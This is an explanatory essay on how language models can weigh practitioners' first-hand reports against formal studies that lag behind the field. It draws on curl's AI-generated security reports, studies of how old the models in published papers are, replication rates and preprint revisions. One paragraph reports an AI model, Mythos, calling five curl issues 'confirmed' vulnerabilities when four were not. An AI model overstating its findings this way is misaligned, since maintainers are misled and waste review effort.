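# How language models should weigh practitioner testimony against lagging formal literature

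## What does it mean to weigh a practitioner's word against a paper?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by drawing on text that people wrote earlier. On a settled subject, the choice of text matters little because textbooks, journals and working professionals mostly agree. In a field that changes within months, they often disagree. The formal literature (peer-reviewed journal articles and conference papers) has passed some checking, but it describes the field as it stood when the authors did their work. Practitioner testimony, a first-hand report by someone who does the work in question, is usually more recent but unchecked. A source's lag is the time between the state of affairs it describes and the moment somebody reads it. A model that must give one answer has to weigh each source's lag against how much checking it has had.

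Suppose that in December 2026 somebody asks a model whether AI can produce working demonstrations of security flaws in open-source software. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in June 2025 on 200 known flaws in C or C++ programs. For each flaw, AI coding agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) received a short description, the error report and the code, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. The highest success rate was 18.0%.

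Daniel Stenberg describes a very different situation in *ignore the slop* (2026). He founded curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, and as a lead developer he reviews the security reports that outsiders send in. In October 2026 he wrote that every report of the past few months had involved AI, and that invented reports, known as slop, had practically vanished since spring. Reporters now often attach a good demonstration of the flaw, which used to be the hard part of their work and is now "just a prompt or two".

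Lee and colleagues counted every attempt, while Stenberg sees only those that somebody thought worth sending, so he could receive mostly good demonstrations even if few attempts succeed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the reports he receives changed. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the share of curl's reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities recovered from below 5% in January 2026 to around 16% by April. Even 16% looks low beside Stenberg's praise, but a report can describe a real bug that is not a security risk, and he notes that AI systems are still bad at telling the two apart. Curl also ended its bounty for valid reports in January, which may have put off the worst senders. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, described the same switch from junk to real reports at about the same time, in a remark that Willison (2026)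 quoted in April.

Always trusting the paper therefore doesn't work, because someone asking in December 2026 would get a figure for the agents of mid-2025. A newer paper can be out of date too. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, presents curl as a representative case of a project overwhelmed by slop, with valid reports down to about 5% and the bounty closed in January. Its account stops there because it relies on Stenberg's earlier writing, and Stenberg dates the turn to around March. A reader who chose the survey over his blog would still be relying on the blog, but on posts that were several months out of date.

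Practitioners who do the same work can disagree, so trusting them requires deciding which ones to trust. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty programme for open-source software. It blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google's reviewers do the same job as Stenberg and reported in the same month. In March, when Kroah-Hartman saw reports improve, other maintainers complained in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) of a flood of AI-written reports that lacked specifics. Payment may explain part of the difference between curl and Google, since Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, but neither statement establishes this.

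A habit can also spread among practitioners well before there is good evidence for it. Many programmers write context files, documents that tell a coding agent about a project's structure and conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents with and without them on three Python projects and detected no gain in correctness, though the test could have missed a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce wasted test runs. Programmers who are convinced the files help may have seen agents work more efficiently and assumed that the results were better too.

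A larger study partly supports both sides. Liu and colleagues examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. Among reports that involved AI and had a verdict from maintainers, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter. But maintainers confirmed bugs discovered by AI about 11 percentage points less often than other reports from the same project and quarter. They did not reject significantly more of the AI-discovered bugs; 62% had no clear verdict. The study can't settle the disagreement between Stenberg and Google, because it covers public bug trackers and curl handles its security reports on a separate platform. It does make it unlikely that either one's experience is representative of open-source software in general.

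### Four kinds of source

A peer-reviewed paper is one that a journal or conference accepted after specialists in the subject read it. A preprint is a paper that its authors release before peer review or without it. *Using blog-like documents to investigate software practice* (Rainer and Williams, 2019) offers a working definition of a practitioner blog: a public, dated web page by an identifiable practitioner, on professional matters, which the author can revise and readers can comment on or vote up. Forum consensus is the view that most participants in an online discussion appear to hold, judging by replies and votes, and no single person vouches for it.

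| Source | Who checks it | How soon it appears | What the author gains or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | An editor and a few specialists, who read the text and seldom repeat the work | Months to years after the work | Papers count toward jobs and grants; a serious error can lead to a retraction, often much later |
| Preprint | The server's moderators, mostly for topic and form | Days after the authors finish writing | Credit for being first; the authors can replace a faulty version |
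| Practitioner blog | Nobody beforehand, readers afterwards | Hours or days after the event | Reputation, clients, sometimes sales; a wrong post costs standing among people who can check it in their own work |
| Forum consensus | Other participants, through replies and votes | Hours | Very little either way, since many accounts are pseudonymous and a mistaken vote costs nothing |

A paper can appear promptly and still test an old system. In *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) the median study evaluated a language model that was 474 days old on the day of publication, and in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, against 3 months for the median preprint. Preprints pay for their freshness with instability. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at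 Project Scale*, posted a study of automatic flaw-finders in January and have since revised it to include newer models such as GPT-5.4. Two people who cite it may have read different experiments. (The revised version still reports many false alarms, which need not contradict Stenberg: Li and colleagues scored the raw warnings of the tools, before any person had sifted them.)

A model needs to judge a practitioner's interests case by case. Stenberg sells support for curl and has used his blog to ask companies for funding, and a large number of serious reports helps that appeal. But he had complained publicly about AI slop since early 2024 and had to reverse himself in front of the same readers. His admission deserves more weight than another complaint would have deserved.

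The source-type prior is how much a reader trusts a kind of source before looking at the content. Researchers who study software practice disagree about how high it should be for blogs, because blogs offer programmers' own accounts of their work but vary widely in quality. Rainer and Williams (2021), in *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research*, analysed a survey of 44 such researchers and found no clear agreement on how credible blog posts are or how to judge them. One difficulty they identify is that the enquiry behind a post, unlike an experiment, has no accepted procedure for a reviewer to check it against. They also noticed that some of the researchers' own answers had the faults people criticise in blogs, such as stating prior beliefs as fact without citations. Rainer and Williams have argued elsewhere that the medium alone cannot determine the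 quality of a text. *Towards a corpus for credibility assessment in software practitioner blog articles* (2021) contrasts this position with frameworks that rank blogs, reports and other informal sources in a hierarchy.

The curl case also supports them, because a document and the evidence inside it can be of different kinds. Ding and colleagues' survey used a systematic search and two independent screeners, but its passage on curl is one man's testimony. Kroah-Hartman's remark is also testimony, but it reached Willison's readers through a blogger quoting an interview.

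### Two routes into a model

How far a language model can weigh sources against each other depends on whether it gets the text in training or while it is answering. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better across a vast body of text. Claims leave traces in those numbers, with stronger traces for claims that many documents repeat, but the byline, date and kind of document are mostly lost. A model answering from memory may therefore repeat that AI security reports are slop without indicating whether the claim came from a maintainer's post from 2024, a journalist's paraphrase or a line in a survey. Repetition probably favours the older view here, since the complaints had two years to circulate before the reversal. The model's memory also lacks anything written after its training text ends.

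In retrieval, software searches the web or a database while the model is answering and adds the pages it finds to the model's input along with the question. The pages usually show their author, date and outlet, so the model can see that a benchmark dates from June 2025 and a post from October 2026. But the search may rank the older, more cited page first, and some pages have no clear date.

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two texts given to a model disagree, or when a text disagrees with what the model learned in training. Source labels affect which text the model favours. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models choosing between conflicting texts favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. A model following that order would rank Stenberg below both, even on what arrives in his own inbox.

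### False or stale

A finding is stale if it was correct when made but no longer holds, and false if it was never correct, whether through error, bad luck or fabrication. Readers easily confuse the two because both kinds of finding conflict with what people now observe.

Stenberg's blog contains a clear example of a false finding. In May 2026 he received an analysis of curl's code by Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one. Three were false alarms and the last was an ordinary bug, so four of the five had never been vulnerabilities. Stenberg's post gives no reason to doubt Lee and colleagues' 18.0% as a measurement of the agents of June 2025, but the conclusion a hurried reader takes from it, that AI agents can seldom demonstrate a flaw, is out of date.

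*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes this distinction between historical measurement and current inference, and warns against using a study's age as a proxy for it. A 500-day-old study may still be the authority on a past intervention, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if it tested one product but states its conclusion about "AI". *Frontier Lag* (2026) found such wording in about half of the abstracts it audited.

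Falsehood and staleness also need different remedies. Repeating an experiment exposes a false result, but repeating Lee and colleagues' test with the same agents would presumably return something near 18% again. Only a test of current agents would help correct the stale inference. Peer review guards against falsehood but adds to staleness because it takes months. Testimony goes stale too, as Ding and colleagues' use of Stenberg shows. Some conflicts involve neither fault. Stenberg and Google may both have described their own inboxes correctly in October 2026, in which case it would be a mistake to ask for a single answer that covers both.

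### Odds and calibration

Probability gives a way to let a source count for something without letting it decide the matter. Take the claim that most AI-written security reports reaching a certain project describe real defects. Before reading anything, a model considers it as likely true as false, which makes the prior odds 1 to 1. It then finds a post by one of the project's maintainers asserting the claim. Suppose maintainers would write such a post 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 60/20 = 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

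posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/1) × 3 = 3 to 1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A model that started at lower odds of 1 to 4 would have reached 3 to 4, or about 43%, after reading the same post.

We cannot tell from one case whether 75% was a good answer. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about three quarters of the claims to which it gives 75% should turn out to be true. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. If half the claims in a collection are true, a model that answers 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which ones are true.

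The ratio is hard to estimate, because a model isn't given figures like the 60% and the 20%. The content of a report can raise it. Bug reports are small pieces of testimony, and Liu and colleagues found that, other things equal, the odds of a report proving valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the failure, while help with the writing made no detectable difference. An author's vested interest can lower the ratio. Rainer and Williams adopt a list of questions from earlier work on judging evidence, and the first is "Is there any vested interest?" If a vendor would praise a product 60% of the time whether or not it worked, the ratio is 1 and the praise leaves the odds unchanged.

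A finding's age also affects its likelihood ratio. Lee and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence about the agents of June 2025. For a claim about the agents of December 2026, its ratio is much closer to 1, because the 2025 agents would have scored 18.0% regardless of how their successors performed. The ratio need not be exactly 1, since the later systems grew out of the earlier ones, and how close it is depends on how fast the field has moved since the experiment.

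## How far does the formal literature lag behind the field?

Several studies from 2026 measured how old the AI systems in published papers are. The simplest measure is model age, the number of days between a language model's release and the publication of a paper that tests it. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Irene Gabashvili calculated the age of the newest model in each of 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, about three quarters of them on health. The overall median was 474 days. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 482 in 2024 and 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Part of the early rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and a paper from 2023 had few old chatbots to test.

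A paper falls further behind the field after it is published. Someone who reads a typical December 2025 paper in December 2026 is reading about a model roughly two and a half years old.

The lag fell slightly in 2026, but the literature did not become more current. Gabashvili found that a newer model in the same line was already out when the paper appeared for 69% of publications in 2023, 92% in 2025 and 97% in 2026. The newer model was not necessarily better at the task studied, but the same number of days now spans more releases. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, found a similar acceleration in how researchers use models as tools. Across 62 models and more than 108,000 papers citing them, each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak use and a 23% shorter time above half of that peak. The data end in 2025 and the estimates cover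 only models that had already peaked, which biases the results towards short lifespans for recent models, though the pattern held when Trišović included only models above minimum ages.

### Before and after submission

Peer review accounts for less of the delay than the time before submission. Gabashvili found the date the journal received the manuscript for 545 journal articles. The median model was already 299 days old by then, and the median article took another 137 days to appear.

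The models in 538 of these articles had a known successor. By publication, the successor was on the market in 494 cases (92%), and in 398 of those (80.6%) it had come out before the journal received the manuscript. If every journal had published on the day of receipt, 398 of the 538 articles (74%) would still have described a model that already had a successor, so removing the wait would have helped fewer than one article in five.

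This may slightly understate the benefit of faster review. The receipt date comes from the journal that published the article, so months spent at journals that rejected it count as time before submission. Preprints offer a rough check because they don't need a journal's approval. Their newest model was still a median of 218 days old at posting, so authors evidently lose months for reasons other than journal review, whether by adopting models late, running the study or writing it up. The dates are not enough to separate these causes. A new preprint can also contain old evidence. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* audited 40 papers, including three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

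Conservation science has a similar but longer delay. In *Reducing publication delay to improve the efficiency and impact of conservation science*, Christie, White and colleagues (2021) examined more than 7,400 tests of measures such as sowing wildflowers on farmland to help birds. On average, results were published 3.2 years after data collection ended. After adjustment for subject and year, the delay was 3.0 years for peer-reviewed studies and 1.9 years for the rest, so most of it would remain even if review took no time. An earlier study they cite found a median wait of 696 days before submission and 402 days at the journal. These studies measure delay from the end of data collection, whereas Gabashvili measures it from the model's release and so includes the research itself. If the conservation figures also included research time, they would be higher still.

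Whether a three-year delay matters depends on what changes in the meantime. Birds probably respond to a strip of wildflowers much as they did three years ago. But Christie and colleagues point out that the world's wind-power capacity grew by a third between 2016 and 2019, so a study of how to keep birds and bats away from turbines could be published after many of the turbines had been built. Language model research also changes quickly enough for such a delay to matter.

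### The strongest designs can be the most out of date

Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials and systematic reviews above other studies because they guard better against bias. In research on language models, the same ranking favours studies of older systems. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif measured this in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, using 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In the half or so of the records where they could date a model, the mean time from model release to publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the spring of 2026. The mean would have reached about 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of models instead of moving to newer ones.

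After adjusting for publication date, and compared with ordinary empirical studies, randomised trials tested models about 14 months older, reviews covered models about 10 months older, and preprints tested models about three months newer. The figure for trials is the least certain, because only 58 trials named a model that could be dated, and a second statistical method gave a gap of about five months, which could be due to chance.

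Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families that still received new versions, trials lagged no more than other designs. Studies of discontinued families accounted for the difference, making up 62% of trials and 16% of preprints. On this account, researchers could close the gap by choosing a newer model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model.

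However, the data don't rule out slow trials as a cause of the lag. The comparison among current families includes 22 trials. It also assumes that any study naming GPT-4 used the newest version available on the day of publication, even if patients interacted with a much earlier one, which hides delay in the families that keep changing. A long trial may also start with a current model and finish after its maker has discontinued it. Choice of model probably explains part of the lag, but how much is unknown.

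A trial can be the best evidence on whether doctors diagnosed better with a chatbot in 2023 and poor evidence on whether they would with a chatbot today. Only half of the trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, while 83% of studies that compared models with one another did. A model that ranked sources by study design alone would often put evidence about the oldest system first without being able to tell which system it was. Preprints are more current, but that isn't evidence of how often their results hold up.

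### Distance in capability

In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured the lag by capability instead of model age, because a company's best and cheapest models can come out on the same day. They searched a large index of research for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They compared the strongest model each paper tested with the strongest model anyone could use at the time of the test.

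The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several, and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so only differences between models are meaningful. A single score can also understate the ability of a model that excels in a narrow specialty.

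The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. The index rose 20 points in the 14 months between those two models, so the median gap is about seven months of progress at that pace. Epoch AI also noted that, when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. By that measure, the best available model could handle tasks about four times as long as the model in the median paper could.

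Gringras and Salahshoor found a stated test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with both a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between two and three months of progress.

The difference may arise because authors who record their dates also choose better models. Reporting does vary by field, with 28% of the medical papers giving a date and 5% of the programming papers. Or the assumed 180 days may be too short. If authors usually test earlier than that, fewer strong rivals existed at the time and the true gap was smaller. Assuming 365 days instead lowers the overall median to 3.83, close to the figure for dated papers. This is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it. If that explanation is right, many researchers start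 near the frontier and fall behind while they finish and publish.

The smaller figure should not reassure a reader, because it measures the gap on the day of the experiment, before anyone can read the paper. Setting the assumption to zero compares almost every paper with the best model available on the day it was published, and the median gap is then 14.84 points, about ten months of progress. The direction of the gap is therefore solid, but its size depends heavily on the date used for the comparison.

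Some of the gap comes from model choice rather than delay, because researchers often test a cheaper or weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Gringras and Salahshoor put the median shortfall from this at 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers where it applied, but most of those papers involve a single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Moving GPT-4's release date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, removes many of these cases from the count and lowers the median to 8.54.

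The abstracts seldom include any warning about this. About half of them draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and the odds of such wording rise by roughly 23% with each year of publication. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* contrasts the statement "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which will stay true, with the claim that language models achieve 68%, which may be wrong by the time it is printed. A model that retrieves only an abstract with the general claim lacks the information to work out how much to discount it.

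### When an old result still holds

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They had expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, well within chance. Dismissing negative papers as a class for being more out of date would therefore be a mistake. Only a new test can show whether a particular failure persists.

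Some failures reported in early studies have disappeared, and it would be wrong to cite those studies against current models. For example, influential early studies concluded that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems, which require finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports results on 360 newly written problems. GPT-3.5 solved none, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234.

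Other weaknesses have persisted. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) compared successive models at judging software requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Newer models did not consistently beat older ones, and their answers often varied more from run to run. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 survey, lists invented facts among the limits that recur in every generation, although it also notes that the rate has fallen. Older papers' finding that models invent facts therefore still holds, but their figures for how often this happens are out of date.

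*GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) reports that newer models have largely stopped overlooking material in the middle of a long text, a well-known fault of earlier models. But when the researchers gave four models 20,000 social media posts at once and asked them to detect signs of depression, accuracy fell to between 50% and 53%. That result is also becoming dated, because GPT-5 and the other models tested have had successors.

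Nobody has established what share of old failures persists, because authors rarely repeat their tests. Only 3 of the 40 papers in the *Half-Lives* audit clearly reran any of their work on a newer model. A model can still take into account that a reported success tends to remain accurate longer than a reported failure, because successors usually keep the abilities of the systems they replace and add to them. In June 2025, Lee and colleagues measured an 18.0% success rate for AI agents demonstrating security flaws. That figure is more useful as a probable minimum for later agents than as an estimate of what they can do. The software-requirements results show that this rule has exceptions.

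### Which claims expire

Carlo Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* proposes dating each claim separately instead of discounting a whole paper for its age. The scheme is meant as an aid to reporting, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts when claims go out of date. The table extends the scheme to settings and theorems.

| Kind of claim | Example | What makes it expire | Speed |
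|---|---|---|---|
| What a system can do, or which is best | "Language models can't plan" | A major new release | Fast |
| Price, speed, refusals | The cost of having an agent fix a bug | Any change by the provider, sometimes under the same product name | Fast |
| Best settings | Worked examples in the prompt improve code | A new release, in some model families | Often fast |
| Mechanisms and patterns of error | Models overlook the middle of long texts | A change in how developers build models | Varies |
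| Human and institutional behaviour | How far doctors trust a chatbot's advice | A change in the people, or in the tool they respond to | Usually slow |
| Theorems | Bayes' rule | Nothing, though its assumptions may stop fitting the case | Never |

Rankings of models go out of date especially quickly. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models take account of genetic evidence that a cancer will resist a drug. OpenAI's GPT-4 series did poorly among the first nine models tested, which suggested that OpenAI's models were worse at the task. The apparent gap between companies closed when the researchers added GPT-5. Someone who had read only the first comparison might have mistaken a difference between model generations for one between companies, and chosen a supplier on that basis.

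Prompting advice such as "always give examples" can go out of date for one model while remaining good for another. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, asked older and newer models to write 218 Python functions, with and without aids such as worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The benefit of these aids shrank or turned into a loss between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but the newer version of Alibaba's Qwen models still gained substantially from worked examples.

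The same study also shows that careful methods can make evidence older. It appeared in August 2026, but its newest OpenAI model dates from 2024. Rudyk and colleagues included only models whose training text ended before the test problems came out in February 2024, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers. This rule excluded every recent model, and some risk remained because the problems come from public code.

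Mechanisms are harder to judge as current or outdated, because the explanation for a failure can still hold after the failure rate changes, or it can stop applying. The early fault with long texts was well documented and still faded. Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures before applying an explanation to a new model, which takes far less work than repeating the study.

Findings about people usually last longer, but many depend partly on a tool. The results of a trial of whether AI makes programmers faster depend on both the programmers' habits and the abilities of one generation of software. Findings about how programmers divide their time or misjudge their own speed may hold for years, while the measured speed-up may be out of date by the next release. A model that cites such a trial should consider separately whether each finding is still current.

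## How often do peer-reviewed papers and preprints hold up?

A finding can be up to date and still be false. Researchers check for false findings through replication, testing the same claim again on new data. The broadest evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, a US military research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology.

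For every claim, the original researchers had found an effect. The replicators used the original materials where they could, and reviewers checked each plan in advance. Most samples were large, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

Researchers most often count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. By that test, 151 of the 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper equally lowers the figure to 49.3%. For about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25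 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

### Why the rate depends on the criterion

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. The last column of the table shows whether a hypothetical pair of studies with the project's median figures would pass each of five criteria. In this pair, the original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 among 545.

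| What counts as success | Papers that passed | The median pair |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new data, pooled, give a significant effect | 74.8% | Passes |
| The new result is compatible with an effect that the original study had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69.3% | Passes |
| The new data alone give a significant effect in the same direction | 49.3% | Passes |
| The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35.5% | Fails |
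| The original estimate lies within the new study's margin of error | 28.6% | Fails |

The same two studies therefore count as a success or a failure depending on the standard. Pooling is generous because every original result was positive, which biases the pooled result upward. The last criterion is oddly strict, since a replication that finds a much larger effect than the original also fails it.

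A language model should use the criterion that fits the user's question. The figure near 50% is the right one for a user who asks whether a teaching method has any effect. A user who is planning a budget around the size of the effect needs a lower figure, and should expect a smaller effect than the paper reports, because the replication found a smaller effect for 80% of papers.

None of these rates measures the share of papers that are true. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or because people now behave differently. An original study and its replication can also use the same faulty measure and reach the same wrong conclusion.

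### Which fields the figures cover

Success rates ran from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure rests on 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. This evidence gives a model no good reason to trust sociology more than psychology. Earlier projects had similar or lower success rates. The New York Times (2026) reports that an effort to replicate 100 psychology papers matched 39% of the original results, and that fewer than half of the results held up when researchers repeated 50 cancer biology experiments.

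SCORE excluded null results and qualitative research, and it drew its papers from fairly prominent journals. Researchers also chose which eligible studies to replicate, partly based on cost, which may have raised or lowered the replication rate. The papers in SCORE are at least eight years old, and many journals have since started requiring authors to share data and code. SCORE did not test any machine-learning papers.

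Other parts of the programme checked papers without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers could obtain the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least roughly the same result for 74% of them, and for 91% of those whose authors had shared both data and code. In a separate test of 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data in their own way, and 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion.

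The programme found only weak relationships among its measures of credibility, so a paper that passes one of these checks cannot be presumed to pass the others. Shared code lets a reader verify the arithmetic, but a model should not take it as strong evidence that the effect would appear in new data.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

People can predict to some extent which findings will replicate. SCORE ran prediction markets, in which participants traded on whether claims would replicate, and also had small groups discuss each claim before estimating the probability that it would. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. The market forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 73% of cases, and the group forecasts in 68%. Given one claim that replicated and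 one that did not, each method gave the higher probability to the one that replicated about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecasters did less well on an unfamiliar subject, early pandemic research. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports 29 replications, of which 19 succeeded. Experienced forecasters classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%. Predicting success every time would have been correct for 66%.

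SCORE built three automated systems to imitate expert judgement, but *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* concludes that they failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science then opened a public competition in 2025, and reports the outcome in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The competition scored entries by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and a team answering 50% every time would get 0.25. None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which used 41 claims about health behaviour.

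In the second round, about 78% of the claims in the models' top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%. These results somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the organisers chose each team's best model after seeing the outcomes. In the third round, the models were also overconfident about the claims they rated highest, perhaps because they had learned from earlier rounds in which more claims replicated. Still, a good forecaster can apparently use the paper and its details alone to move the starting figure of 50% down to about 30%, or up to somewhere between 60% and 80%.

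People still predict replication better than machines, as far as results on different claims can be compared. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median entry in the second round ranked a pair of claims correctly 66% of the time, ten points below the human forecasts in SCORE. Combining human and machine forecasts may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that markets with both human and artificial traders mostly matched or beat markets with artificial traders alone.

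### What changes between preprint and journal

Tyner and colleagues found a replication rate near 50% among papers that had all passed peer review. To find out what peer review contributes, researchers have compared preprints with the journal versions of the same studies.

*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021. Journals had published 119 of them by October 2022. Of these, 65 (54.6%) had substantial changes, most often to the numbers for the main outcome or the choice of secondary outcomes. The conclusion changed in two of the 119 (1.7%). One trial went from no benefit to a benefit after the authors changed their statistical method. In the other, the authors withdrew the preprint over errors in the analysis, and the published version no longer reported a benefit. Where the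 main result differed and both versions gave it as an odds ratio, the typical change was about 1%.

Two further comparisons support this. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprints and journal articles of 547 clinical studies of several designs. It judged the interpretation the same in 96.2%, although the main numerical results matched exactly in only 81.1%. It used the latest version of each preprint from before acceptance, so its figures miss any mistakes the authors had already fixed. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) found no changed conclusions among 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs, but it excluded 13 trials whose preprints gave only interim results, where a reader would most expect a change.

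Studies of the first months of the pandemic found more changes between versions. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined a sample of 184 papers that had reached a journal by the end of April 2020. It found a major change to a conclusion in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others, but only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) found a changed conclusion in 24% of 139 studies.

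Part of the gap between 1.7% and 24% comes from the definitions. Bai and colleagues counted a change only if one version claimed a benefit and the other did not. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted an added or deleted warning that the findings were uncertain, and they included changes between successive versions of a preprint. A loose definition can greatly affect the count. *An evaluation of the preprints produced at the beginning* of the 2022 mpox emergency reports that 42% of 60 abstracts highlighted different results after publication, but in more than half of these the authors had added a result.

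Randomised trials usually have a plan registered in advance, which leaves less room for the conclusion to change. Many of the earliest COVID-19 papers were instead hurried observational studies of small groups. A language model should therefore treat a preprint from the first weeks of an emergency as more likely to be revised than the figures for trials suggest.

Agreement between a preprint and its published version is limited evidence that the findings are correct, because if reviewers miss a flaw, both versions contain it and still count as consistent. These studies measure how often review changes a paper. A low rate could mean that the preprints were sound or that the reviewers were not thorough.

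Only a replication can test a preprint directly, and the 29 replications of pandemic research are a rare example. They succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 49% to 55% for journal papers in SCORE. The topics differ, and with so few studies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 80%. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that social-science preprints are much less reliable than journal articles.

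### Preprints that never reach a journal

Studies that compare preprints with their published versions leave out preprints that have no published version. These made up 22% of the trials that Bai and colleagues followed and 23% of the preprints that Janda and colleagues followed for two years. In *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023), 51% of preprints were still unpublished after 12 months.

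The reassuring figures overstate how well preprints hold up if the missing preprints are worse than the rest, and Bai and colleagues found that they probably are. At any given time, trials with a low risk of bias were about three times as likely to be published as those with a high risk, and large trials were about twice as likely as small ones. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that the published and unpublished drug trials had similar basic characteristics.

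Authors have reasons other than bad results for leaving a preprint unpublished. Sommer and colleagues asked 152 authors why they had not published theirs, and only 12 replied. Seven said their papers had been rejected, and three said they lacked time. The official reasons for rejection included a lack of novelty and too few figures or tables, neither of which makes a result false.

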